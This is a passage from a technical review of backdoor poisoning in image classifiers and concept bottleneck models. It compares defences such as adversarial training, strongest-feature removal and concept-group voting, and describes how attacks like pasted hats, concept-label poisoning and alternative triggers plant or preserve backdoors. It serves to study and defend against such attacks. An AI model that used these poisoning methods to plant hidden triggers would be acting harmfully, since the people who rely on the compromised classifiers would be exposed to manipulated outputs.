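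Training against spatial distortions worked much better. The defender shifts the pixels of each training image slightly, in whichever way raises the loss most, instead of changing their colours. Against the checkerboard, this gave 84.21% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 3.03%. Random distortions that reduced accuracy by about the same amount left the attack success rate at 44.98%, so choosing the worst distortion matters. Gao and colleagues think these distortions break up the small pattern, which keeps the network from learning to rely on it.

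The blended-trigger attack faintly mixed a Hello Kitty cartoon into the whole of each poisoned picture. Spatial training only reduced the attack's success rate to about 80%, probably because stretching the cartoon slightly barely changes it. Training against ℓ∞ changes of just 4/255 cut the success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, with 87.17% clean accuracy.

ℓ∞ training works well against a blended trigger because the trigger changes each pixel only a little. If the cartoon makes up 10% of the mixture and one of its pixels is 80 steps brighter than the matching pixel in the picture, blending changes that pixel by 8 steps, whereas a patch can change it by 200. In a longer version of the study, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that training at 8/255 almost removed the backdoor when the cartoon made up 15% of the mixture or less, and greatly weakened it at 20%.

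#### Combining the two

Since defenders don't know what trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined spatial training with ℓ∞ training at 2/255. They tested this against seven attacks, including patches, blended patterns and slight warping of the whole image. On CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, average attack success fell to 5.46% and clean accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points, though one blended attack still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

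This is the best evidence that a form of adversarial training can stop many backdoors at once. But the ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 is a quarter of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so the network probably has less protection against ordinary adversarial examples than networks trained at the usual budget.

They also tested an adaptive attack, which succeeded less than 3% of the time against ℓ∞ training at 8/255, but they did not test it against the combined method. This attack also hid the trigger from the training images, and even against ordinary training it succeeded at most 48.68% of the time. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how the combined method would fare against an attacker who designed a trigger to survive both kinds of change.

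Spatial training can also handle only a limited amount of poisoned data. When the attacker changed labels as well, Gao and colleagues needed a larger spatial budget, and even that didn't stop a patch attack that poisoned 10% of the training set.

### A trigger inside the training budget

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ran a test in which adversarial training defeated the backdoor. They added a faint "X" to the top-left corner of MNIST digits and relabeled them as the attacker's class. The "X" changed each pixel by at most 0.3, the same limit used in adversarial training. The table gives their results when the attacker's class was the digit 0. Robust training error is the share of training images that the adversarially trained network misclassified under attack.

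| Poisoned share of training set | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Robust training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% |

The defence works here because adversarial training already covers the trigger. When the network trains on a clean 7, the search for the worst change to the image includes adding the "X", and the correct label is still 7. A poisoned 7 with an "X" and the label 0 contradicts this. The network can't fit both examples, and there are more clean ones, so it mostly fails to learn the poisoned labels. Robust training error therefore rises by roughly the share of poisoned images.

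Manoj and Blum proved a general version of this result. If a defender has enough data, knows which changes an attacker might make and can minimise the robust loss, then either the resulting classifier will resist the backdoor or the robust loss will be high and the defender will reject the data.

High robust training error is a useful warning of poisoning only when there is a reliable baseline for clean data. On MNIST, an error of 13% is suspicious only because clean data gives 9%. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks can misclassify about half of their test images under attack, so a one-point rise from 1% poisoning would be hard to notice. Clean-label poison would also be harder to detect this way, because a 0 marked with an "X" is still correctly labeled 0.

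#### Spare capacity

In Manoj and Blum's model, an attacker can plant a backdoor only if the learner can label triggered inputs arbitrarily without changing its answers on normal data. They call this ability memorisation capacity.

The corner pixels of MNIST digits are almost always black. A linear classifier can give those pixels almost any weight without affecting its accuracy on normal digits, so an attacker can poison the training data to turn them into a trigger. In this model, the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training set, so adding clean data doesn't necessarily weaken it. A classifier that uses only sensible features on clean images may still be vulnerable to a trigger.

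### Training against simulated poisons

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts adversarial training, which ordinarily simulates test-time attacks, to simulate poisoning instead. The method splits each batch of training images in two and perturbs one part so that learning from it would make the network misclassify the other. It then trains the network on both parts with the correct labels.

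The experiments mostly tested targeted poisoning, which aims to make a network misclassify one chosen test image that the attacker doesn't alter. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack succeeded in 18 of 20 trials against an undefended network and in none against a defended one, even though the attackers had prepared their poison on a model trained with the same defence. The defence also worked against attacks that weren't used in its training. It reduced the success rate of one hidden-trigger backdoor attack from 55.59% to 3.32%.

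Training on simulated poisons lowers accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training does. In a test where the defender retrained only the last layer, ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 cut attack success from 100% to 5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.97% to 77.80%. Training on simulated poisons cut attack success to 10% and left accuracy at 88.64%. The spectral signatures filter stopped every attack, with accuracy at 92.09%, but it had done no better than chance against the stickers used by Weng and colleagues.

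#### Noise patches and logos

Geiping and colleagues also tested two visible triggers of 4 by 4 pixels, a noisy checkerboard and a Firefox logo. They added these to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images without changing labels. As a defence, they pasted different kinds of patches into images during training. Clean accuracy stayed above 91% with each defence in the table.

| Patches used in the defence | Attack success, noisy checkerboard | Attack success, logo |
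|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89% | 79.68% |
| Random noise | 29.77% | 66.06% |
| Worst-case patches found by search | 62.70% | 79.86% |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.80% | 25.62% |

Training with noise patches lowered the noise trigger's success rate by 40 points but the logo trigger's by only 14. Training with patches cut from other photographs worked against both triggers. Searching for worst-case patches took about six hours instead of about 20 minutes and had little effect, probably because good patches are hard to find by optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' spatial experiments, by contrast, searching for the worst change worked much better than choosing one at random.

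Pasting in pieces of other images is a common form of data augmentation called CutMix. Gao and colleagues tested CutMix too, and found that it weakened clean-label attacks but did much less against dirty-label ones. The good results against the logo may therefore depend on the attacker not changing the labels.

### Labels, trigger size and budget

The table compares the main experiments. Success rates are for ordinary training and for the stated defence.

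| Experiment | Trigger and labels | Poisoned share | Changes trained against | Success, ordinary | Success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, MNIST | Sticker, correct labels | 5% | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| Manoj and Blum, MNIST | Faint "X", changed labels | 5% to 30% | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 100% | 0% to 5% |
| Weng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Sticker, correct labels | 5% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
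| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard, correct labels | 0.5% | Spatial distortions | 100% | 3.03% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Blended cartoon, changed labels | 5% | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 98.47% | 4.56% |
| Geiping and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Logo, correct labels | 5% | Random noise patches | 79.68% | 66.06% |

The results differ mostly because some defences train against changes that resemble the trigger and others do not. The two MNIST experiments used the same budget but got opposite results. The "X" trigger changed each pixel by at most 0.3, while a sticker that turns a black pixel white changes it by 1. On CIFAR-10, spatial training defeats the checkerboard trigger but not the cartoon, while training with a small ℓ∞ budget defeats the cartoon but not the checkerboard.

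The labels on the poisoned images help explain whether a poorly matched defence strengthens an attack or just fails to stop it. Dirty-label patches succeed almost every time against ordinary networks, so adversarial training can hardly make them more effective. Clean-label triggers are often harder to learn, which leaves more room for the increase in success that Weng and colleagues found. Trigger and training details also matter, since the clean-label checkerboard succeeded 100% of the time against an ordinary network with only 0.5% of the images poisoned.

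None of these experiments varied the labels, the strength of the trigger and the training budget independently, so how much each contributes is unknown. It is also unclear how well the successful defences would work against other triggers. Small distortions can break up a checkerboard a few pixels wide but would probably leave a large everyday object intact.

### Removing a backdoor after training

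Adversarially trained networks tend to learn triggers, which can make those triggers easier to remove later. The Neural Cleanse defence finds a pattern that would send images to the target class, then retrains the network on images carrying this pattern, with varied labels. Weng and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a complex watermark as the trigger. Attack success fell from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. The training method may not account for the whole difference, because the ordinary network had faced a dirty-label attack and the adversarially trained one a clean-label attack.

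Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found another way to use adversarial examples for repair. When they attacked a backdoored network without aiming for a particular wrong class, it assigned most of the adversarial examples to the backdoor's target class, whereas those for a clean network were spread almost evenly over all classes. Inside the backdoored network, these adversarial examples also produced features similar to those of images with the trigger.

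Fine-tuning on the adversarial examples with their correct labels therefore weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. This is consistent with Weng and colleagues' findings, because the trigger in their training data always appeared with the attacker's label, while in the repair, the images that the network treats as similar to triggered ones have labels from many classes. Niu and colleagues themselves warn that adversarial training on poisoned data doesn't prevent a backdoor.

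### The cost of resisting backdoors

In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) studied dirty-label backdoors with kernel regression, a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. In a simplified case, m nearly identical poisoned examples shift the score of a triggered input towards the attacker's class by

m / (c + m)

where c grows with the size of the training set and with the strength of the usual penalty on complex solutions. If c is 100, then 10 poisoned examples shift the score by 0.09, 100 shift it by 0.5, and 1,000 by 0.91. More poison always helps the attacker, but by less and less.

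Granziol then added a penalty on the squared input gradient and proved that a stronger penalty weakens the poison but always makes the model fit its training data less closely. To learn either backdoors or unusual but genuine examples, the model must change its output sharply in certain directions, and the penalty suppresses such changes in both cases. A worse fit to the training data doesn't always mean lower accuracy on new data, so experiments are needed to measure any loss in test accuracy.

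The table gives results for a deep image network with 2% of the training images poisoned.

| Strength of penalty | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

With 90 epochs, or passes through the data, the strongest penalty nearly stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by about six points compared with the weakest. Longer training restored most of the lost accuracy but also most of the backdoor's effect. Granziol sees some improvement in the trade-off from longer training, but it looks slight here because 450 epochs with the strongest penalty gave almost the same accuracy and attack success as 90 epochs with the middle one.

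These results seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues, whose gradient penalty made the backdoor more successful. A likely reason is that the two attacks label their poisoned images differently. During training, a dirty-label trigger has to outweigh the image's other features, which requires a steep change in the network's output, and the penalty discourages that. A clean-label trigger only has to add to evidence for the correct class. The strengths of the two penalties also aren't directly comparable, and success might have fallen again if Weng and colleagues had used a stronger one. Running both kinds of attack on the same network over a wide range of penalty strengths would show which explanation is right.

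## Ordinary objects as backdoor triggers

Someone checking the training data might notice a checkerboard in the corner of a photograph, but a hat is less suspicious. Khaddaj and colleagues generated images of hats, pasted them onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels, and trained a classifier on the modified dataset. When they then added hats to pictures of other things, the classifier most often predicted "cat".

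A hat used as a backdoor trigger is probably the hardest case for the claim that stable features protect a classifier. Small pixel changes can't hide the hat, anyone can name it, and it predicts the label in the training data. An explanation that highlighted the hat would be accurate, but anyone could still control the classifier's output by adding a picture of a hat to the input.

An attacker may not need to poison the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues could make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet predict "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else.

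### Can a detector tell a trigger from a feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that triggers can't be distinguished from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. They reason that a trigger fits the definition of a feature, that an attacker can choose a trigger that looks natural, and that nobody has a mathematical description of natural images that would show which patterns don't belong. Classical statistical methods can often discard tampered data because they assume that the clean data follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, but photographs aren't guaranteed to follow one.

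The premise about definitions is sound, since the definition of a feature doesn't depend on who put the pattern there. But a defender may have information that isn't in the images. If every picture of a cat with a hat came from the same uploader in the same week, that would be suspicious even if the pictures looked natural.

The hats only partly support the premise that triggers can look natural. They were computer-generated and pasted on, so software that looks for signs of editing might detect them. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that more careful editing or a diffusion model could solve this problem. An attacker could also photograph real cats in real hats, so that the pictures would be unedited and correctly labeled.

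The tennis ball trigger works without editing the training data, but it is less clearly an attack than the hat. Labelling a dog in a hat "cat" is wrong under any labelling rule, whereas "tennis ball" is arguably a correct label for a picture of a dog with a tennis ball, because the picture contains both and ImageNet gives each picture only one label.

On the last premise, nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, but people do know that a hat isn't part of a cat. That knowledge is an assumption about the data, so it doesn't refute the argument, which rules out only detectors that assume nothing. Backdoors may still be detectable in practice, but every detector depends on an assumption that some attacker could violate.

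### What existing defences assume

Spectral signatures and many other filters rely on poisoned images producing unusual activations, so an attacker who knows this can design poison whose activations overlap with those of clean images. Neural Cleanse and similar methods assume that the trigger is small or has some other particular form. The hat violates this assumption because it is large, yet it is still inconspicuous.

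A defence by Jin, Sun and Rinard instead assumes that training on poisoned images doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. This assumption is reasonable when the attacker has changed the labels, since a dog labelled "cat" is a bad example of a cat. It can fail when the labels are correct, because a classifier still learns something about cats from an image of a cat in a hat.

Certified defences assume that the natural features a classifier needs appear in more training images than the attacker can alter. One such defence trains many models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote, so a few poisoned images can change only a few votes. But if an attacker can alter 500 images, a protected classifier can't safely depend on anything that appears in fewer than 500, such as the markings of a rare dog breed. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that accuracy on real data depends heavily on rare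 features, so these defences can guarantee protection only against small amounts of poison.

A defender who knows more about the setting can assume a narrower range of triggers. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) looked for triggers that a person could wear, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their method included the true trigger among its top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), such physical triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

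### The strongest feature in the training set

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, they treat a feature as a yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains a red square. The feature's support is the set of training images that have it. Its output function is

g(k) = average margin on images with the feature, when k training images have it

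where the margin is the network's score for the image's label minus its highest score for any other class. The average covers only images that the network didn't train on. For a poisoned image, the label is the one the attacker chose. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose a network's average margin on images with red squares is −6 if it has trained on no such images and +4 if it has trained on 250. The margin rises by 10, an average of 0.04 per image, so the strength must be at least 0.04 at some point between 0 and 250 images. Any successful backdoor must produce a rise like this, which is why Khaddaj and colleagues expect triggers to be strong.

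They go further and assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with equally large support. If a natural feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the attacker's trigger instead. This slightly changes the task, from finding what an attacker did to finding what an attacker could best exploit. An attacker who is satisfied with occasional success could also plant a trigger weaker than some natural features.

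To measure strength, they put a small red square on 500 of the CIFAR-10 training images (1%) and changed the labels of those images to a single class. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, so the number of red-square images in each half varied by chance around 250. The margin on red-square images rose with the number of other red-square images in the training data, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

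#### Searching for images that reinforce each other

A real defender doesn't know which images contain the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore used the 100,000 networks to fit a simple model for each image z. It predicts the margin on z by adding up a weight for every training image that a network trained on. The strength of a feature is then approximately the average, over the images z that have it, of

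(average weight of images with the feature) − (average weight of images without it)

Finding the strongest feature now means finding the group of images that most improve each other's margins. An exact search is infeasible, so the algorithm starts with a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this helps. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes. Khaddaj and colleagues then removed the 10% of training images that appeared most often in these groups and retrained the classifier.

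The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in eight settings. In some of the attacks with correct labels, the attacker also added adversarial noise to make the animals and vehicles harder to learn from.

| Labels of poisoned images | Poisoned share | No defence | Spectral signatures | Jin and colleagues | Strongest feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed, first trigger | 1.5% | 87.94% | 73.78% | 0.70% | 0.81% |
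| Changed, first trigger | 5% | 96.38% | 95.40% | 0.67% | 1.44% |
| Changed, second trigger | 1.5% | 50.49% | 10.44% | 0.58% | 1.18% |
| Changed, second trigger | 5% | 99.21% | 95.85% | 0.75% | 2.30% |
| Correct, with noise | 1.5% | 15.66% | 0.80% | 0.71% | 0.92% |
| Correct, with noise | 5% | 58.57% | 0.67% | 0.66% | 0.77% |
| Correct, no noise | 5% | 26.09% | 9.17% | 9.90% | 3.56% |
| Correct, no noise | 10% | 50.62% | 24.72% | 26.07% | 3.42% |

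Removing the strongest feature kept attack success below 4% in every setting and lowered clean accuracy by about two or three percentage points. The defence by Jin and colleagues did slightly better in six settings but worse in the last two. Its assumption is least likely to hold in those two, because the poisoned images are undamaged pictures with correct labels.

The new assumption failed at first when the first trigger was on 5% of the images. Half of the training set already contained so many triggers that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. A random poisoned image ranked above a random clean one only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained the networks on 30% of the data instead of half, this rose to 99.3%. But they found the problem by comparing the rankings with a list of the poisoned images, which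 a real defender wouldn't have.

They tested the algorithm only on small artificial triggers, such as a black pixel or a 3-by-3 black square, not on hats. It would probably flag real cats in hats along with the edited ones, because it cannot tell them apart. It would also remove a tenth of the images from an unpoisoned training set.

### Backdoors without poisoning

The tennis ball is an example of what Tao, Wang and colleagues call a natural backdoor in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022). (This is not the Tao team that studied poisoned image sets.) Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 ordinary models from the internet for input changes that would make the model assign most inputs to a chosen class. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65.

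A patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused one ImageNet classifier to assign 93.82% of the validation images to the target class. Adding the word "tomatoes" flipped a sentiment classifier's output for 90% of test film reviews.

Most of these triggers are patterns that the search produced by optimisation, not ordinary objects. Tao and colleagues think they exploit low-level patterns that networks learn from the training data. Most of the triggers they built using three CIFAR-10 networks also worked more than 70% of the time on networks with other designs, which suggests that the data are the main cause. One exception to the low-level triggers is the composite trigger, which replaces half of a picture with half of another. It succeeded 99.95% of the time on average, but a picture made from two halves may not have one correct label.

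Tao and colleagues also tested five ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different ℓ2 budgets. At the smaller budgets, they still found patches that worked more than 70% of the time. At a budget of 5.0, an effective patch had to be larger than their size limit, but the network's clean accuracy was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary network.

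They also searched for triggers that change the style of the whole picture, like a photo filter. These succeeded 20% of the time against the network with a training budget of 1.0 and 60% of the time against the one with 3.0, so adversarial training with a larger budget didn't reliably give more protection. The comparison uses only one network at each budget, and a better search might have found a more effective trigger at 1.0. Still, there is no reason to expect this training to stop these triggers, since a filter can change every pixel by far more than the budget allows.

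Retraining on the triggers themselves worked better. When Tao and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 network against patches, the patches' success rate fell from 94.99% to 26.93% and clean accuracy fell by only two percentage points, but the composite trigger still succeeded every time.

### Named concepts as triggers in CLIP

In *C^2 Attack*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in image classifiers without altering any images. The classifiers were built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They used an interpretability method to score how strongly each training image expressed a named concept, such as "clock", then relabeled the highest-scoring 1% as the attacker's class. After training, the classifiers assigned other images with high scores for the concept to that class.

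On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with each of ten concepts, and clean accuracy fell from 98.1% to between 96.4% and 97.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, success rates were between 90.0% and 93.6%. Five defences that cut the success rate of a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 to 2.1% or less left that of the concept attack at 92.2% or more. Several of these defences try to disrupt a pattern added to the image, but the concept attack doesn't add one.

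However, a person probably could not see all of these triggers. CIFAR-10 consists of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, so very few of its pictures can contain an oven or an air conditioner, yet both concepts worked perfectly. The scores for "oven" must mostly reflect something else that the method has labelled with that word, and a defender who looked for ovens would find nothing. The perfect result for "airplane" means little because the target class was also "airplane" and most of the selected pictures probably showed planes already.

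The attack also leaves evidence in the labels. It changes about 500 of them in a training set of 50,000 images, and anyone who compared them with the pictures would see that many were wrong. Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the whole training process, so nobody else may be able to check. With the pasted hats, the evidence is in the edited pictures, since the labels are correct.

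### After the known trigger stops working

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that a backdoor may remain even after an auditor has identified its trigger and retrained the network until that trigger no longer works. They planted four kinds of trigger in image classifiers and calculated the average difference between a network's features for triggered and clean images, which gives a direction in feature space. Moving the features of clean CIFAR-10 images along this direction raised the average probability of the attacker's class from about 7% to nearly 100%.

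They then searched for small changes to each picture that would raise the probability of the attacker's class and move the features in this direction. They call these changes alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10, one repair method cut the success rate of the original triggers to between 8.6% and 21.1%, but alternative triggers still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After another method was used, the original triggers succeeded about 8% to 10% of the time and the alternatives 63% to 85%.

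These figures may overstate how much of the backdoor was left. Abad and colleagues optimised a separate change for every picture, with changes of up to 32/255, and ordinary networks are easy to fool that way even without a backdoor. A standard targeted attack, which ignores the backdoor direction, succeeded 98.18% of the time at 8/255 against a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor. Abad and colleagues report no equivalent search on networks that were never poisoned, so we can't tell how much of the success after a repair comes from the backdoor and how much from ordinary adversarial vulnerability.

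Niu and colleagues had earlier found that attacks with no particular target mostly pushed images into the backdoor's class. In the networks that Abad and colleagues tested, however, that class was among the least common outcomes. A defence that looks for a bias towards one class would therefore miss these backdoors.

A low attack success rate for the known trigger is weak evidence that a repair has worked, because other inputs may produce similar features and also activate the backdoor. An auditor who describes the trigger as "a white square in the corner" has identified only one input that activates it.

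### Deciding whether a feature should count

Under Tao and colleagues' definition of a backdoor, a trigger must change the model's answer for most inputs without changing the answer a person would give. Nobody can calculate what a person would answer for every possible picture, so in practice they replace the condition about human answers with a limit on how far the trigger may change the image or its features. That limit would exclude a large hat, even though a person would still call a dog in a large hat a dog.

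A person can ask whether adding the feature to another picture should change its label. Adding a hat to a picture of a dog shouldn't change the label to "cat". For the tennis ball, the answer depends on whether the label is supposed to name the main subject or anything in the picture. Antlers are a harder case because they are good evidence of a deer in ordinary photographs, even though pasting them onto a horse doesn't make it a deer. A classifier that ignored them would probably lose accuracy. Whether to rely on them depends on what the classifier is for and whether anyone is likely to tamper with its inputs. Nobody can determine this from the training data, because all three features predict their labels there.

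A developer could look through the images that Khaddaj and colleagues' algorithm flags instead of deleting them automatically. If many were cats in hats, the developer could add correctly labelled pictures of dogs and people in hats, which would weaken the link between hats and cats without discarding real photographs. This would work only if the flagged images shared a feature that a person could recognise, and the "oven" images in CIFAR-10 suggest that software does not always name the shared feature reliably.

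## Classifiers that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model learns named concepts during training, whereas the method that produced the unreliable "oven" scores attaches names to the features of an existing model. The bottleneck model first predicts the concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. So if recognisable features protect a classifier, this design should benefit more than most.

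### From image to concepts to species

Koh and colleagues proposed the general design in 2020. A standard test is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which researchers usually describe with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak size. For a photograph of a blue jay, a first network g might give "blue wings" a score of 0.95 and "red crown" a score of 0.05. A second network f predicts the species from all the scores, so the prediction for an image x is f(g(x)). A person can read the concept scores, correct a wrong score and see whether the predicted species changes.

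Developers can train the two networks in sequence, fixing g before they train f, or jointly, so that errors in predicting the species also affect how g predicts concepts. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022), jointly trained models got the species wrong for 19% of birds, compared with 24% for sequentially trained models. But the jointly trained models got 13% of individual concepts wrong, compared with 7% for the sequentially trained ones.

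Only the second step, f, is easy to understand. In these bird models it is a single layer of weights, while g is Inception V3, an ordinary image network. Nothing in the design stops g from recognising blue wings by a faint texture. The concept labels in CUB encourage such shortcuts, because every bird of a species gets the same labels. A photograph in which the wings are hidden is still labelled with their colour, so g has to predict that label from something else in the picture. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier work in which saliency maps for a single concept did not show where that concept was in the image.

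### Whether the bottleneck protects the label

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* that concepts filter out irrelevant detail, so small changes to an image should affect the label less. They measure vulnerability by the gradient of the output with respect to the input. In a bottleneck model, this gradient combines how fast the concepts change with the pixels and how fast the output changes with the concepts. They expect the gradient to be smaller than in an ordinary network.

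The mathematics doesn't support that expectation, because the same formula applies at any layer of any network and puts no limit on either rate. If an attack raises the score for "blue wings" by 0.5 and each unit of that concept adds 4 to the score for a species, the species score rises by 2. The filtering has to happen in g, which can be as fragile as any other network.

Rasheed and colleagues compared bottleneck models with an ordinary network that had the same layers but no concept labels. On CUB, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005, the sequential bottleneck was 10.7 percentage points more accurate under attack than the ordinary network and 9.03 points more accurate than the joint bottleneck. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget is about 1.3/255, a sixth of the usual 8/255. At budgets between 0.0005 and 0.001, the ordinary network did better. On handwritten digits, the sequential bottleneck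 was only 3.67 points more accurate than the ordinary network.

Adversarial training reversed the result on CUB. The ordinary network then beat the bottlenecks by about nine points and also did better at attack budgets it hadn't trained on. Rasheed and colleagues still conclude that bottlenecks are inherently more robust, but the comparison after adversarial training matters more for a developer who expects attacks.

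### Changing the concepts but not the label

Sinha and colleagues studied attacks that corrupt the explanation by changing the predicted concepts while keeping the predicted label the same. In one example, a small change to a knee X-ray makes the model predict severe bone spurs but leaves its grade for the disease unchanged. A doctor who trusted the concepts might prescribe drugs or surgery for a problem the patient doesn't have.

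An erasure attack removes a concept the model had predicted, an introduction attack adds concepts it had not predicted, and a confounding attack does both. Sinha and colleagues tested these attacks on handwritten digits with 12 concepts, on CUB, and on knee X-rays with 10 medical concepts. They drew 500 test images from each dataset and skipped those where the model already got the label or too many concepts wrong. The table shows the share of concepts the erasure attack removed.

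| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid (concepts first, then everything) | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An attack that ignored the concepts removed at most 4% of them from the joint models, so this kind of damage requires an attack that targets the concepts.

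The introduction attack on the joint bird model added new concepts equal to 33% of the number the model had originally predicted, while 92% of the original concepts remained. On digits, the additions equaled 114% of the original number. Adversarial training of the joint models reduced the additions to 13% on birds and 18% on digits.

An attack can erase concepts without changing a label that depends only on them, partly because of how Sinha and colleagues count concepts. For digits and birds, they count a concept as present if its score is at least 0.5, and the erasure attack stops as soon as the score drops below that. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 removes "blue wings" from the explanation but barely changes the input to f. Some of the erased concepts may therefore have been borderline, and showing scores instead of a yes or no would make those attacks less misleading. This wouldn't help with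 the X-rays, where a concept counted as erased only if its value had moved by more than 2.

The defence trains the model on images altered to increase concept error as much as possible, along with the clean images. This made the explanations harder to manipulate but less accurate on unaltered photographs. On birds, the hybrid version raised species error from 19% under ordinary joint training to 28%, and concept error from 13% to 18%.

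The size of these attacks is hard to judge because Sinha and colleagues list budgets of 30 for digits, 0.2 for birds and 10 for X-rays without putting them on a common scale. Doubling the budget for birds raised erasure from 65% to 99% in the joint model, but only from 23% to 31% in the hybrid model with adversarial training.

They also conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, perhaps because the concepts pick up spurious correlations with the label. The erasure results fit this conclusion, but under the confounding attack on X-rays, the sequential model's concepts moved further on average than the joint model's (1.06 against 0.57).

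### Backdoors in the concept labels

A concept bottleneck model needs concept labels for its training images, and an attacker can poison those labels too. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, planted backdoors this way without altering any images. Their attack, CAT, sets a fixed group of concept labels to chosen values in a small share of the training examples and changes the class labels of those examples to the attacker's target class. The combination of concept values is the trigger. Basic CAT uses concepts with little relevance to the target class to make the changes less noticeable, while the stronger CAT+ searches for the values most closely associated with that class.

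They tested both versions on CUB and on Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs. The trigger covered 20 of CUB's 116 concepts and 17 of the 85 in Animals with Attributes. Before poisoning, the models had 80.70% accuracy on CUB and 84.68% on Animals with Attributes.

| Data | Poisoned share | Clean accuracy after CAT+ | Success of CAT | Success of CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2% | 80.26% | 24.36% | 77.65% |
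| Birds | 5% | 78.82% | 35.90% | 87.51% |
| Birds | 10% | 75.53% | 59.28% | 93.01% |
| Animals | 2% | 82.87% | 31.43% | 25.32% |
| Animals | 5% | 80.62% | 50.03% | 45.37% |
| Animals | 10% | 76.99% | 64.80% | 65.32% |

These success rates assume that the attacker can write the trigger directly into the model's concept predictions at test time. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker couldn't do this and would need an image that makes g predict the whole combination. The introduction attacks suggest that an attacker who knows the model could shift some concept predictions in the desired direction, but shifting 20 specific ones at once is harder. The experiments therefore show that f learns the backdoor, but not how often a photograph could activate it.

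The attack's success also depends on the target class. The table shows results for the first class in each dataset, and on CUB that class was among the easiest to attack. With the same trigger size and 10% poisoning, some other bird species were hardly affected.

Being able to read the concepts didn't help people much in spotting tampered examples. Three computer vision experts looked at the concepts of 60 bird examples, half of them with the trigger, and tried to pick out the tampered ones. Their F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. Flagging all 60 would have scored 0.667, about the same as the best expert. A pattern spread over 20 of 116 concept values is much harder to see than one wrong wing colour next to a photograph.

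#### Voting between groups of concepts

ConceptGuard (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Guarding the Gate*) groups concepts with similar names, trains a separate classifier on each group and combines their predictions by vote. It resembles the certified defences that split up the training images, but it trains each classifier on every image, using only some of the concepts. If the trigger concepts fall into a few groups, the remaining classifiers can outvote the corrupted ones.

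With 5% of the training set poisoned, dividing the bird concepts into four groups cut the success rate of the CAT attack from 44.66% to 11.55% and that of the CAT+ attack from 89.68% to 17.16%. Dividing the animal concepts into six groups cut the success rate of CAT from 48.24% to 13.68% and that of CAT+ from 63.81% to 9.24%. Accuracy on clean bird photographs barely changed.

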